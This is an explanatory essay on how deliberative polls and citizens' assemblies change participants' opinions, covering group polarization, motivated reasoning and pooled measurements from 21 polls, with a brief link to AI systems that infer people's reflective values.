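# How structured deliberation changes people's views and values, and what that implies for reflection conducted by AI

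## What deliberative forums are, and what they measure

A deliberative forum is a meeting at which ordinary citizens, usually chosen by lottery, spend a day or more learning about and discussing a public question before giving their views. Political scientists call the group a minipublic because the organizers try to make it resemble the wider public. Minipublics have advised governments on nuclear reactors, hospital sites, pensions and abortion law. The OECD, in *Citizen participation and deliberation*, tracked 716 such processes that public authorities ran in 28 of its member countries between 1979 and 2023, and academics have run many others as experiments. Researchers have often surveyed participants before and after, so these forums are one of the few places to observe large numbers of people changing their minds under known conditions.

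### Why ask what people would think?

An opinion poll records what people think now, but on many public questions the typical respondent has barely considered the issue before the interviewer asks about it and has little information to draw on (Fishkin and Luskin, 2005, *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*). Philip Converse, an earlier scholar of public opinion, compared the answers that the same people gave to the same questions two years apart. The pattern was roughly what he would have seen if a few people held steady opinions and far more answered at random. He called the seemingly random answers "nonattitudes". One citizen's opinion rarely decides anything, so it is reasonable for people to spend little time studying subjects such as pension reform.

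Some political scientists think this ignorance matters little or not at all. One view is that people use shortcuts, such as cues from a party they trust, and end up with roughly the opinions they would hold if they were well informed. A weaker version is that individuals make mistakes, but their errors cancel out, so the overall balance of opinion is about right. If either view is correct, informing people would not change poll results much.

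James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, expected people's poll answers to change once they had learned about an issue and discussed it. In 1988 he proposed a way to test this, which he named the deliberative poll. Organizers poll a random sample of the public, give its members good information and time to argue, and then poll them again. The second set of answers should approximate what the public would think if it had, as Fishkin put it in 1995, "a better opportunity to consider the question at issue" (quoted in Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger 2010, *Is Deliberation Neutral?*). The method has now been used more than 150 times in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*.

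Deliberative forums appeal partly because they can influence policy. In eight polls on electricity supply in Texas, beginning in 1996, the share of people willing to pay a little more each month for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent. The state's regulators and legislators drew on those results in decisions that, according to Fishkin's *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (2019), took Texas from last to first among the states in wind power.

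The other part is philosophical. Moral and political philosophers have long asked what people would choose under better conditions than their own. The best-known case is John Rawls's "original position", in which imaginary people choose principles of justice without knowing what place in society they will occupy. A philosopher who sets up such a thought experiment must stipulate how the imaginary people reason, and Fishkin and Luskin point out that apparently trivial differences in the set-up can lead to dramatically different principles. They would rather rely on how actual people behave.

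### A deliberative poll, step by step

The first deliberative poll, on crime, took place in Manchester in April 1994. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, describes it in detail from start to finish.

The researchers drew a random sample of voters in three stages. They selected forty parliamentary constituencies from all of Britain except the north of Scotland, then one polling district in each, then individual voters from the electoral register. Interviewers completed the first survey with 869 people, a response rate of 74 per cent, and mentioned the televised debate in Manchester only at the end of the interview. This order matters because people who know about the debate start to prepare for it, and the first survey is supposed to record their opinions before any preparation.

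Many public meetings fail because they attract mainly people who like meetings. To draw a broader group, the organizers offered an expenses-paid weekend in a good hotel, a tour of a television studio, the chance to question politicians, and £50. 301 people came. Luskin and colleagues compared them with the interviewees who stayed at home and found statistically significant differences on 14 of 102 survey items, most of them small. The clearest gap was in knowledge. On five of eight factual questions, those who came were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to know the answer.

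Before the weekend, each participant received a booklet, drafted by journalists at the *Independent* newspaper, that set out the main proposals for dealing with crime and the arguments on each side. In later polls, an advisory board representing different sides of the issue has typically checked the text for balance and accuracy. Participants in the crime poll also began following the news more closely and discussing crime with family and friends. The researchers count those weeks at home as part of the treatment, although people at home mostly talk to others who already agree with them.

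In Manchester, the organizers randomly assigned participants to twenty discussion groups of about fifteen people, each led by a trained moderator. Random assignment brings people together with strangers they would seldom meet otherwise and whose opinions differ from their own. Moderators in these polls have to keep the discussion civil, draw out the shy, restrain the talkative and make sure the group hears every major argument in the booklet. They also train not to hint at their own views.

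The groups also drew up questions for panels of experts and politicians with opposing views. Over the weekend, participants spent about five and a half hours in their small groups and five hours questioning the panels, with crime experts on the Saturday and members of Parliament from the three main parties on the Sunday. That is far more time than most people ever spend on a policy question.

Finally, everyone answered the opening questionnaire again, alone and in confidence. Participants in a deliberative poll don't vote, give a show of hands or try to reach a common position. Each group only has to agree on which questions to ask the panel.

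The Manchester poll had no control group, though later polls often do. A control group is a separate random sample whose members answer the same questions at about the same time but do not take part in the deliberation. Suppose a notorious murder fills the newspapers in the weeks between the two surveys. Everyone's views on sentencing may harden, and without a control group the researchers would wrongly attribute that change to the weekend's deliberation. If support for longer sentences rises by 10 points among participants and by 8 in the control group, the deliberation plausibly accounts for only 2 of those points. America in One Room, a national poll in the United States in 2019, had a control group. Even with one, the comparison is imperfect, because participants have accepted an invitation that some people in the control group would have declined.

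Fishkin argues that a deliberative forum supports a "hypothetical inference" that the sample's conclusions are those the whole population would reach if it could consider the issue in depth under good conditions. The inference holds only if the sample resembles the population and the conditions are in fact good. Random selection does much to make the sample representative, but it is harder to certify that the conditions are good, because somebody has to define "good". Fishkin and Luskin define it with a list of procedures. Speakers should back their arguments with reasonably accurate facts and respond to the other side's arguments. Participants should listen with respect and judge a point on its merits, whoever makes it. Every view held by a significant part of the public should get attention. Fishkin and Luskin deliberately don't require people to accept any particular moral premises.

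### Polls and citizens' assemblies

The other format that matters here is the citizens' assembly. Its members are also chosen by lottery, but they meet over many sessions, write recommendations together and vote on them, usually by majority. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė compared the formats using cases that the OECD had collected up to 2020. Assemblies averaged 90 members and 18.8 days of meetings over 47 weeks, while deliberative polls averaged 226 participants and 1.6 days. The assembly figures come from only six cases, all from Canada, Ireland and France or similar national and regional exercises, so they show little more than the scale of assemblies.

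The difference in task affects what each kind of forum can show about reflection. Assembly members have to find wording that enough of their colleagues will support. If they finish closer together than they began, the arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have been doing what the organizers asked. Poll participants have no such reason to converge. An assembly's report also records only what a majority would sign, so readers can't tell how far any one member moved unless researchers ran their own surveys. But assemblies give members ten times as long to think as polls do, and governments have used them for questions that involve people's deepest commitments, such as abortion.

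The formats can overlap in practice. In 2017 the South Korean government let a deliberative poll of 471 citizens decide whether to finish two half-built nuclear reactors, so the participants had good reason to treat the questionnaire as a ballot. They favoured finishing the reactors by 59.5 to 40.5 per cent.

### Beliefs, policy attitudes and values

Suppose a woman tells an interviewer that more burglars should go to prison. This is a policy attitude, meaning how strongly she favours or opposes a particular policy. It rests on an empirical belief, that prison deters burglars from reoffending, and a value, that people ought to be safe in their own homes. A value here is a general standard by which she judges many policies. Over the weekend, a criminologist convinces her that prison makes burglars more likely to reoffend. She now wants fewer burglars sent to prison, still because she thinks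 people ought to be safe in their own homes.

A man in her group moves exactly as far on the same question. His beliefs about what prison does have not changed, but after listening to a former prisoner he cares more about second chances and less about retribution. The survey's policy question shows the same shift for both of them, even though only his values changed.

The Manchester figures have this ambiguity throughout. On a five-point scale, average support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19, while agreement that prison hardens criminals rose from 3.35 to 3.48. Kirby reported in the *Independent* that the share who thought prison an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57 to 38 per cent. Beliefs and policy attitudes moved together, but these figures don't establish that the change in beliefs caused the change in attitudes. The poll also can't show whether values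 changed, because Luskin and colleagues expected little change and asked the value questions only once, before the event. They repeated 49 questions on policy, eight on matters of fact and three on more debatable beliefs.

A few of the policy questions come close to being questions about values. One made participants choose between the risk of convicting the innocent and the risk of letting the guilty go free. After the weekend, more of them preferred to risk letting the guilty go free. They may have come to care more about fairness to the accused, or they may have learned that courts make more mistakes than they had thought.

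Other studies sort the questions more finely but still don't fully separate values from policy attitudes. Gastil and colleagues classed 65 survey statements from deliberative polls in several countries as empirical beliefs (25), policy recommendations (21) or personal opinions or values (19). Their example of the last kind is "I approve of the No Child Left Behind Act", which expresses an attitude to a single American education law. They urge organizers to keep the types of question separate. Most research on deliberation measures policy attitudes, so whether a study supports conclusions about values depends on the questions its participants answered.

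Studies may report net change, which is the shift in the average, or gross change, which is the average size of individual shifts regardless of direction. In Manchester, average support for the death penalty barely moved, from 3.80 to 3.79, but 42 per cent of participants gave a different answer the second time. Some of them surely answered carelessly, while others changed their minds in opposite directions.

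### The attitude nobody can observe

Showing that deliberation improved people's attitudes is harder than showing that it changed them, because researchers need a standard for improvement. The usual standard is the full-consideration attitude, which is what a person would think about an issue with unlimited information and reflection. By definition, this attitude best fits the person's own values and interests, so two people can have different full-consideration attitudes on the same policy without either being mistaken.

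Attitudes can be placed on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour). Let A₁ be a person's attitude before the event, A₂ her attitude afterwards, and F her full-consideration attitude. The surveys measure A₂ − A₁, but the case for deliberation requires that A₂ is closer to F than A₁ is. Suppose her support for prison falls from 0.8 to 0.6. If F is 0.5, the weekend reduced her distance from F from 0.3 to 0.1, but if F is 0.9, it increased that distance from 0.1 to 0.3. The survey result is the same in both cases. Because F can't be observed, researchers have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the people who learned most also changed their attitudes most.

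The definition also takes a person's values as given and identifies the policy that best serves those values. This works well enough for the woman who changed her mind about what prison does, but much less well for the man whose values shifted, because it is unclear whether F should follow from the values he arrived with or the ones he left with.

### Four questions for the evidence

Researchers cannot measure F, so they have to look for patterns in the changes they can measure. The first is direction, meaning whether views move the same way across different topics and countries, such as toward equality or leniency. A regular drift might mean that reflection favours certain conclusions, or that the format does. The second is extremity. If a group that leans slightly one way comes out leaning further, its members may have reinforced one another instead of weighing the arguments. The third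 is similarity, which differs from extremity because the members of a group can grow more alike by settling near the middle. The fourth is persistence. Participants surveyed on Sunday afternoon are at their most absorbed in the subject, and their views could be quite different the following year, when they are back among their usual friends and newspapers.

Some proposals would have AI systems work out what people would value if they were better informed and had thought longer and more carefully, and then act on the result. These proposals assume that reflection leads to reasonably stable values, and that these values depend more on the person than on the procedure. Deliberative forums partly test both assumptions in humans. In a 2005 footnote, Fishkin and Luskin left open the possibility that new technologies might one day substitute for dialogue with other people, though conversation was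 the only method they knew of that met their standards.

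## Theory: what discussion should do to opinions

Theorists of deliberative democracy have mostly expected discussion to moderate people. As Lindell describes this view, participants with extreme opinions listen to others and come to see some merit in what they think. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew on nearly forty years of psychology experiments to argue that discussion usually makes people more extreme.

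### The law of group polarization

Sunstein's law is that discussion tends to move members of a group to a more extreme position in the direction they already leaned. For example, people who mildly favour gun control tend to favour it strongly after discussing it together. "Extreme" is relative to where the group began, so a group can polarize without anyone in it becoming a fanatic.

The research began with experiments on risk. In the early 1960s J. A. F. Stoner, then a student at MIT, gave male management students twelve dilemmas. In one, they had to decide how sound a new company would have to be before a man with a secure lifetime job should leave to join it. The students answered alone, then agreed on a unanimous answer in groups, then answered alone again. Twelve of the thirteen groups accepted more risk than their members had beforehand, contrary to what most people at the time assumed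 about committees. In the final private answers, 39 per cent moved toward risk, 16 per cent moved toward caution, and the rest did not change. Later researchers found dilemmas that made groups more cautious, such as whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain. Groups generally moved further in the direction their members already leaned, and those that leaned more strongly moved more.

Sunstein gives two main explanations. One is that people respond to the arguments they hear, and a group that leans one way will produce more arguments for that side. Suppose six neighbours discuss gun laws after a school shooting. Each knows two arguments for stricter laws and one against, so each leans mildly in favour. If no two of them know the same argument, everyone ends up with twelve arguments for and six against. Arguments in favour now outnumber those against by six rather than one, so if they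 are about equally persuasive, everyone favours stricter laws more strongly. This happens without anyone giving in to pressure or arguing dishonestly. If six neighbours who lean the other way join them, each with one new argument for and two new ones against, there are eighteen arguments on each side, and sharing them moves everyone to the middle.

Real groups probably pool their arguments less thoroughly than this. They tend to dwell on information most members share and neglect what only a few know, according to Quillette's *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019).

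The other explanation is that people compare themselves with those around them. Sunstein (2002), in *On a danger of deliberative democracy*, imagines someone who thinks of herself as keener on gun control than most people. Say she puts her support at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and believes the typical person is at 0.5. Then she joins a group whose average is 0.7 and discovers that she is typical there. To keep seeing herself as keener than most, she moves to 0.8. If several members do the same, the average rises. Conformity alone would draw members toward the group's average without changing it.

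Some evidence suggests that comparison shifts opinions even without arguments. When experimenters told people what others had answered but allowed no discussion, the shift toward risk was about half as large as the shift with discussion. But Sunstein concedes that these people may have taken the other answers as evidence of what was right, rather than protecting their image. In his 2002 essay, he adds a third cause, which is that people become more confident when they learn that others agree with them, and more extreme as they become more confident.

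The remedies differ too. Balanced briefing materials can supply the arguments that a lopsided group lacks, but they do little to stop members from comparing their positions with one another's. Private questionnaires and a ban on shows of hands should do more to prevent that.

Mixing people with opposing views can moderate their opinions, at least on some topics. Sunstein describes a study of six-person groups, each made up of two opposed trios, in which discussion moved people toward the centre. They moved most on obscure facts, such as the population of the United States in 1900, and least on familiar controversies, such as capital punishment. Discussion changes little when people have already heard most of the arguments on both sides.

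Sunstein also reports a pattern that the law of group polarization doesn't predict. With David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, he studied how juries set punitive damages against companies. Discussion raised low awards as well as high ones, and in 27 per cent of cases the jury's award was at least as high as the highest any juror had chosen beforehand. In a follow-up, a substantial majority of law students agreed that it was easier to argue for a larger award than a smaller one. Jurors who want a larger award can say "We need to send a powerful signal", and those who want a smaller one have no equally persuasive argument. So discussion can move groups in one direction wherever they begin, because one side is easier to argue. If this happens in deliberative forums, a regular shift toward some value would be weak evidence that careful reflection favours it.

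Polarization doesn't necessarily make a group's views worse. Sunstein thinks it probably fuelled the movement against slavery. But he objects that the two mechanisms would push a group further in the direction it started, whether or not that direction was right.

### Motivated reasoning

Unlike the six neighbours in the example, who take every argument at face value, real people often want one side to win. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals (wanting the right answer, whatever it is) from directional goals (wanting to reach a particular conclusion).

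A man who wants to believe that prison works may remember the burglar who reoffended after community service and forget the one who reoffended after prison. He will still feel objective, because he doesn't notice that he has searched only part of his memory. But Kunda argues that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and strong opposing arguments often force them to give up that conclusion.

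Experimenters have motivated people to be accurate by telling them that they will have to justify their judgments, or that their judgments will become public or affect somebody's life. In one study that Kunda reviews, people judging guilt in a simulated murder trial gave less undue weight to whatever evidence came first if they expected to have to justify their verdict. People who were told this only after the evidence, but before giving their verdict, did no better than people who were never told, presumably because they had already taken in the evidence carelessly.

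The two kinds of goal should produce different results from the same meeting. Suppose ten supporters and ten opponents of longer prison sentences meet to discuss the issue. If directional goals dominate, each side will look for flaws in the other's arguments and accept its own uncritically, so the two sides should stay where they are or move further apart. If accuracy goals dominate, people who had previously heard mostly their own side's case should find that the other side has some good points, and the gap should narrow. Accuracy goals help much less in an enclave, where everybody already agrees, because even careful reasoners would be weighing a lopsided set of arguments and would still move toward a more extreme view.

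A deliberative poll should encourage participants to aim for accuracy, because they know in advance that they will spend a weekend discussing their reasons with strangers, which resembles the conditions in Kunda's studies. The confidential final questionnaire should limit social comparison and reduce social pressure, but it also somewhat weakens the motivation to be accurate, because nobody has to defend their final answers.

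Kunda points out that wanting to be right helps only people who have a better way of reasoning available and recognize it as better. In one experiment, irrelevant details swayed people more when they expected to have to justify their predictions about a person, apparently because they were thinking harder about everything.

Psychologists still use Kunda's distinction, but they have not settled when each goal prevails. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, argue that one person can hold both goals at once, and that directional goals probably grow stronger the more an attitude matters to someone's identity. If that is right, polls on electricity supply and immigration could turn out quite differently under identical rules. Hutmacher and colleagues also consider it an open problem how to tell whether a biased judgment comes from motivated reasoning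 or something else.

### Social dynamics and weighing the merits

In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) use these ideas to make predictions about groups. They think discussion changes attitudes through two broad mechanisms, and that the pattern of change gives a clue to which one caused it.

They call one of them social dynamics. People seek approval and avoid disagreement, which should make a group's views more alike and pull their average toward the nearer extreme. Some members are also less articulate or assertive, or the group pays them less attention, and these are often the socially disadvantaged, so the average should move toward the views of the advantaged. A discussion driven by social dynamics should usually produce homogenization, group polarization and domination together.

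The other mechanism is weighing the merits, or considering the arguments and evidence with an open mind. This should bring people closer to the views they would hold if they had fully considered the issue. There is no obvious reason for those views to be more extreme or closer to those of richer members.

Sunstein's lopsided pool of arguments doesn't fit neatly under either heading, because the six neighbours weighed every argument on its merits and still polarized. Luskin and colleagues deal with this partly by definition. They count a discussion as deliberation only if its arguments are wide-ranging and don't all favour one side, so an enclave doesn't qualify, however honest its members are. Luskin and colleagues think most everyday conversation also falls far short.

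### Measuring the three changes

Sunstein had already compared his law with early deliberative polls, with mixed results. In Manchester, participants moved away from the tough line on prison that most of them initially favoured, a shift he credited to the balanced briefing materials. In other polling results, the share who wanted more legal pressure on fathers to pay child support rose from 70 to 85 per cent, as the law predicts, but the share who wanted divorce to be harder rose from 36 to 57 per cent, which the law doesn't predict. He concluded that much of the data supported the law, and attributed the exceptions to some mixture of statistical noise, outside materials and the members of particular groups. With so many possible explanations, figures for a whole sample can't show whether the law holds. The law describes what happens within small groups, so a fair test has to measure each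 group separately.

Luskin and colleagues do this with three formulas. The scale still runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, but A₁ and A₂ now stand for a group's average attitude. The standard deviations s₁ and s₂ measure how widely members' attitudes spread around that average.

Homogenization is H = s₁ − s₂. It is positive when members grow more alike and negative when they grow apart. Its highest possible value is 0.5, reached when a group starts with half its members at 0 and half at 1 and ends in perfect agreement.

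Group polarization is P = S(A₂ − A₁), where A₁ and A₂ are the group's average opinion before and after discussion, and S is +1 if A₁ is above 0.5 and −1 if it is below. P is therefore positive whenever the average moves toward the extreme it was already nearer to. A group that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has a P of 0.1, and so does a group that goes from 0.4 to 0.3. A negative P counts as moderation, but the word can mislead, because a group that goes from 0.6 to 0.1 has a P of −0.5 despite ending further from neutral than it began.

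Domination is D = R(A₂ − A₁), where R is +1 if the advantaged members' average started above the whole group's and −1 if it started below. Luskin and colleagues define advantage in several ways: being a man, having more education or income than the median participant in that poll, or all three at once. D measures only how the group's average moved. It would be positive even if the advantaged members never spoke and the group moved in their direction for other reasons.

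To show how much movement a given H represents, Luskin and colleagues imagine a group of twenty. Four members start at 0.6, and two start at each of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.245. If one member moves from 0.2 to 0.3, another moves from 1 to 0.9, and the other eighteen stay put, the average is still 0.6 but the standard deviation falls to 0.230, so H = 0.015.

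The other measures can be read the same way. If a group of twenty has an average of 0.6 and five members each drop by 0.1, the average falls to 0.575 and P = −0.025. If only three members drop by 0.1, and the advantaged members started at 0.8, D = −0.015.

H also doesn't capture changes in the order of people's attitudes. Suppose four people start at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and each moves halfway to the average, finishing at 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65. In a second group with the same starting attitudes, the four finish at 0.55, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.45. H is about 0.11 in both groups, but the first group kept its order, while in the second the most sceptical member overtook two of the others. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Polarization* that conformity would produce the first pattern, and that the second suggests people reconsidered. They propose measuring the change in order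 with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of people before and after discussion. It is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second.

Careless answering would also reshuffle people, so τ is informative only with a control group. H needs one too, because Goyal and colleagues found that people who answered the same survey twice, without discussion in between, also tended to converge.

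### Why honest reflection can widen disagreement

Luskin and colleagues argue that the H, P and D scores a good discussion should produce depend on how people originally formed their opinions. A score above zero therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the discussion did damage.

Some outside forces, such as like-minded friends and news that suits its audience, push people apart and away from the middle. They move the better-educated and better-off furthest because those people see more political messages. Suppose these forces have raised a group's average support for longer prison sentences to 0.7, when it would be 0.6 if everyone had considered the matter fully. A weekend of weighing the merits might lower it to 0.66, giving a P of −0.04. The spread of opinions would probably shrink too, and the average would tend to move away from the views of the advantaged.

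Other forces hold people near the middle. Most people have never thought about pension reform, so they answer close to 0.5. Suppose the group's average is 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the average after full consideration would be 0.7. Over the weekend, people near retirement learn that the reform would help them, and some younger workers learn that it would cost them money. The average rises to 0.6 and the standard deviation to 0.12, so P = 0.05 and H = −0.07. The group has polarized by Sunstein's definition, and its members disagree more than before, but the discussion has done them good because they better understand how the reform would affect them.

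Luskin and colleagues see no strong reason to think that either set of forces is much more powerful than the other, so they expect weighing the merits to produce each of the three changes about half the time. Because politics has grown more tribal, they expect perhaps slightly more homogenization and slightly less polarization and domination. They expect social dynamics to produce each change well over half the time. As a rough test, if H, P and D average well above zero across many groups, the discussions were probably not very deliberative. If the averages are close to zero, as they were in 21 deliberative polls, weighing the merits probably played a large part.

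The test can be wrong in both directions. Averages near zero could also come from groups in which hardly anyone changed their mind, so researchers have to check the gross change as well. Or social pressure could have pushed groups outward while the arguments pulled them back. The half-and-half forecast also assumes that the outside forces are roughly in balance. On a topic that most people had ignored, honest reflection could polarize group after group, and researchers using the test would wrongly blame social dynamics. To rule that out, they would need to know how far people started from their full-consideration attitudes, which nobody can observe.

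## Pooled surveys: do groups converge or move to extremes?

One discussion group is not enough to test Sunstein's law. If its members become more extreme, they may have pressured one another to conform, or the side they moved toward may have had the stronger arguments. Luskin and colleagues therefore calculated homogenization, group polarization and domination for the small groups in 21 deliberative polls, to see whether any of the three happens regularly.

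The polls took place between 1994 and 2009. Eleven were in the United States, five in Britain, two across the European Union, and one each in China, Australia and Bulgaria. Five of the polls took place online. Topics included whether Britain should keep its monarchy, what to do with an airport in New Haven, Connecticut, and which public works the Chinese township of Zeguo should build first. 5,736 people took part in 372 groups, or about fifteen to a group.

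The unit of analysis is the group-issue pair, meaning one group's answers on one issue before and after the event. Together, the polls covered 139 issues and produced 2,601 pairs.

An "issue" here is often an average of several survey questions. In the Manchester poll on crime, one issue combines fifteen questions on punishment, ranging from community service to the death penalty. Averaging makes the measure steadier because careless answers partly cancel out, but it loses detail. In Manchester, support for prison fell while support for the death penalty barely moved, and the average includes questions on both.

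### How far the groups moved

All three measures use the scale from 0 to 1, and a score above zero means that the change in question occurred.

| Measure | Average score | Share of pairs above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization (H) | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Group polarization (P) | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination (D) by men | 0.008 | 46.4% |
| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | 44.7% |
| Domination by those with higher incomes | 0.000 | 48.5% |
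| Domination by those with all three advantages | −0.015 | 46.6% |

These numbers are small. On a five-point question running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", each step is worth 0.25, so in a group of fifteen, one member who moves one step shifts the average by about 0.017. The average P is therefore equivalent to one or two members moving one step away from the extreme their group leaned towards, while everyone else did not move.

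The domination scores are smaller still. The largest, −0.015, matches the previous section's example in which three people out of twenty moved by 0.1. If only two had moved, D would have been −0.010, which the paper misprints as −0.10, a large shift. For men's influence, the average D is positive even though fewer than half the pairs moved toward the men's view, so the movements toward that view must have been larger than those away from it.

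Convergence is the clearest result, since it happened in about six out of ten pairs. But for a group that starts with a standard deviation of 0.245, like the twenty people in the previous section's example, an H of 0.013 means the spread narrows by only about 5 per cent.

Participants did change their opinions, which makes scores this low informative. Gross change averaged 0.203, or about four fifths of a step on a five-point question. Net change, ignoring its direction, averaged 0.092. Luskin and colleagues describe an imaginary sample that would produce almost the same figures, in which nearly two thirds of members change their answer: a fifth move from neutral to agreement, another fifth from neutral to strong agreement, and 24 per cent from disagreement to strong disagreement.

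Some of that movement is surely noise. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each member of a group of fifteen moves up or down by 0.2. The ups and downs will seldom balance exactly, so the group's average will typically shift by about 0.04 in one direction or the other. Chance could therefore account for a good part of the 0.092, though probably not all of it. Chance has less effect on the average of a whole sample, which is much larger than a single group. In *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change*, Han, Fishkin and Luskin found that statistically significant net change was far more common than not across 22 deliberative polls. Its size varied with the issue and the setting.

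### Movements that cancel out

Groups moved by 0.092 on average, but by only −0.022 when direction is counted, so many of their movements must have cancelled out. Because P is just the shift in a group's average with a plus or minus sign attached, we can estimate that groups that polarized moved by about 0.08 and groups that moderated moved by about 0.10. In a group of fifteen, a P of 0.08 is equivalent to five members each taking a step toward the extreme. Group polarization was therefore common in these polls, though slightly less common than moderation, and some of it was substantial.

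The domination scores also combine opposite movements. Less educated members moved 0.023 toward the better educated, and the better educated moved 0.057 toward them. Men and women also moved closer together, as did richer and poorer members, and in each case the advantaged side moved further. This could reflect mutual persuasion, but survey error would produce a similar pattern. Each side has only seven or eight people in a typical group, so their averages differ partly by chance and will tend to look closer in the second survey even if nobody has changed their mind.

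The figures for people with all three advantages are harder to follow. Everyone else moved 0.066 toward them, while they moved only 0.031 toward everyone else. Everyone else made up about four fifths of participants, so the groups' averages should have moved toward the advantaged by roughly 0.05, but the reported D is −0.015. Luskin and colleagues note that the share of disadvantaged members varied from group to group, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the result for combined advantage deserves less trust than the others.

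### Did participants weigh the merits?

Averages this close to zero suggest, by the rough test described in the previous section, that participants mostly weighed the merits, and Luskin and colleagues conclude the same. They also note that the small departures from zero are what we would expect if discussion were undoing the effects of one-sided news and social inequality, but they call this suggestion too faint and uncertain to draw a lesson from.

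The results are good evidence against strong social pressure that works the same way in most groups. They are much weaker evidence that people weighed the merits, because other processes would produce the same pattern. If participants had changed their answers at random, gross change would be high, about half the groups would polarize, and all three averages would be near zero. If each group had followed its most forceful speaker, P and D would again average about zero, as long as those speakers held a mixture of views and were not mainly rich, educated or male. Members would also converge somewhat, as they did in 59.5 per cent of pairs.

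Nobody can observe full-consideration attitudes, so researchers have to use indirect evidence to rule out these possibilities. If good discussion is what changes minds, people who experienced a better discussion should change more. *How Deliberative Experiences Shape Subjective Outcomes* (Knobloch and Gastil, 2021) pooled surveys from fifteen Citizens' Initiative Reviews, in which a small panel of citizens studies a ballot measure and writes a statement about it for other voters. Participants' ratings of the process were only weakly related to changes in their opinions. This gives Luskin and colleagues little support, but it doesn't refute them, since a person can weigh the arguments carefully and decide that her original opinion was right.

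Survey error can also make a group look more moderate than it has become. Suppose a group's true average is exactly neutral, at 0.5, but careless answers put it at 0.53 in the first survey. The second survey will have different errors, so the average will probably fall back toward 0.5, which counts as a P of about −0.03. If the first errors had put the group at 0.47, its return to 0.5 would also count as −0.03. For groups near the middle, noise therefore tends to look like moderation and hardly ever like polarization. It probably accounts for some of the average P of −0.022, and the true average may be zero or even slightly positive.

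The convergence may also be partly an artefact of taking the survey twice, because Luskin and colleagues did not compare the discussion groups with people who took it twice without discussion. Goyal and colleagues made that comparison in two later polls. Among people who had no discussion, the variance of answers typically fell by 6.8 per cent in one poll and 5.8 per cent in the other. If the spread starts at 0.245, falls of that size correspond to an H of about 0.008, more than half of the 0.013 that Luskin and colleagues found. The comparison is rough, because Goyal and colleagues' figures describe whole samples rather than small groups, and both of their polls took place online. But it suggests that discussion itself may have homogenized people even less than the pooled average implies.

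Both corrections bring the averages closer to zero. This strengthens the claim that deliberative polls don't routinely homogenize or polarize people, but it weakens the idea that they undo the effects of one-sided news and inequality, because that idea depends on the same small departures from zero.

One finding fits the favourable interpretation less well. Homogenization and polarization tended to occur together, as they should if social pressure were at work in some groups. The correlation between H and P across pairs was 0.358, which Luskin and colleagues call modest. They suggest that convergence may cause polarization, or that both may have a common cause. Part of the correlation may be arithmetic, because a group that moves toward one end of the scale has less room to spread out.

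The number of pairs also makes the evidence look larger than it is. Groups in the same poll read the same booklet and heard the same experts, so they will often move together for reasons unrelated to the dynamics inside each room. In that respect the data are closer to 21 observations than to 2,601. Luskin and colleagues also acknowledge that the countries and topics were not chosen at random, but they found only trivial differences when they looked separately at online polls and at polls outside the English-speaking democracies.

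Fishkin and Luskin have spent much of their careers running and defending deliberative polls, so they have a stake in the result. But they have put their data in a public archive, which lets sceptics rerun the analysis.

### The authors' case for the format

Luskin and colleagues point to the large gross change as evidence that participants were not simply being defensive. They estimated that the domination score, D, would stay within 0.015 of zero whether 20 per cent or 80 per cent of a group were disadvantaged. They also cite a study by Alice Siu in which advantaged and disadvantaged participants spoke roughly the same number of words.

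They accept that other kinds of forum sometimes produce strong homogenization, polarization and domination, and they credit these results to the design of the deliberative poll, including its random groups and the absence of any shared decision. The format also strongly discourages people from announcing their overall position during the discussion. A participant should say "this policy would reduce burglary", which others can examine, rather than "I support this policy".

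This explanation is plausible, but 21 polls that all share these features can't show which of them matter. Luskin and colleagues themselves say there is little systematic evidence on the effects of particular features. Researchers need experiments that change one feature at a time.

They also propose using the three measures to judge other forums, because a discussion with strong and frequent polarization "may not be much of a deliberation". This comes close to making their conclusion true by definition, because if a strongly polarized discussion doesn't count as deliberation, no result could show that deliberation polarizes people.

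It also isn't obvious that organizers should be pleased when groups become more moderate. In *the “America in One Room” experiment*, Levine suggests that mixing people with different views may put radicals and their ideas at a disadvantage. A socialist placed at random among fourteen strangers will usually find few allies, however good her arguments are. We can't tell from near-zero polarization scores whether the group considered her arguments fairly.

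### Reviews that include other kinds of discussion

Luskin and colleagues studied one format, while Caluwaerts and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberation and polarization*, reviewed 80 published studies of formats from short classroom discussions to citizens' assemblies that met over several weekends. Of the 67 studies that found an effect, 29 found that discussion increased polarization and 31 found that discussion reduced it.

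The overall split is even, but results differ widely between kinds of group. Of the 11 studies that used only like-minded groups, 7 found more polarization and 3 found less. Of the 42 studies of mixed groups, 11 found more and 23 found less. Facilitators also seem to matter. Polarization increased in 11 of the 46 studies with facilitators and decreased in 24, whereas it increased in 14 of the 25 studies without them and decreased in 4. Deliberative polls use both mixed groups and moderators, so their results are consistent with this review.

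But these features tend to occur together. Political scientists usually study moderated groups with briefing materials, while social psychologists more often give small groups a short task. About 59 per cent of the studies in political science journals found that discussion reduced polarization, compared with 16 per cent of those in social psychology journals. Caluwaerts and colleagues can't tell whether this is because of the formats or because each discipline prefers to publish the result it expects. They also suggest that facilitators, who often work for the researchers, may let participants know what the researchers hope to see.

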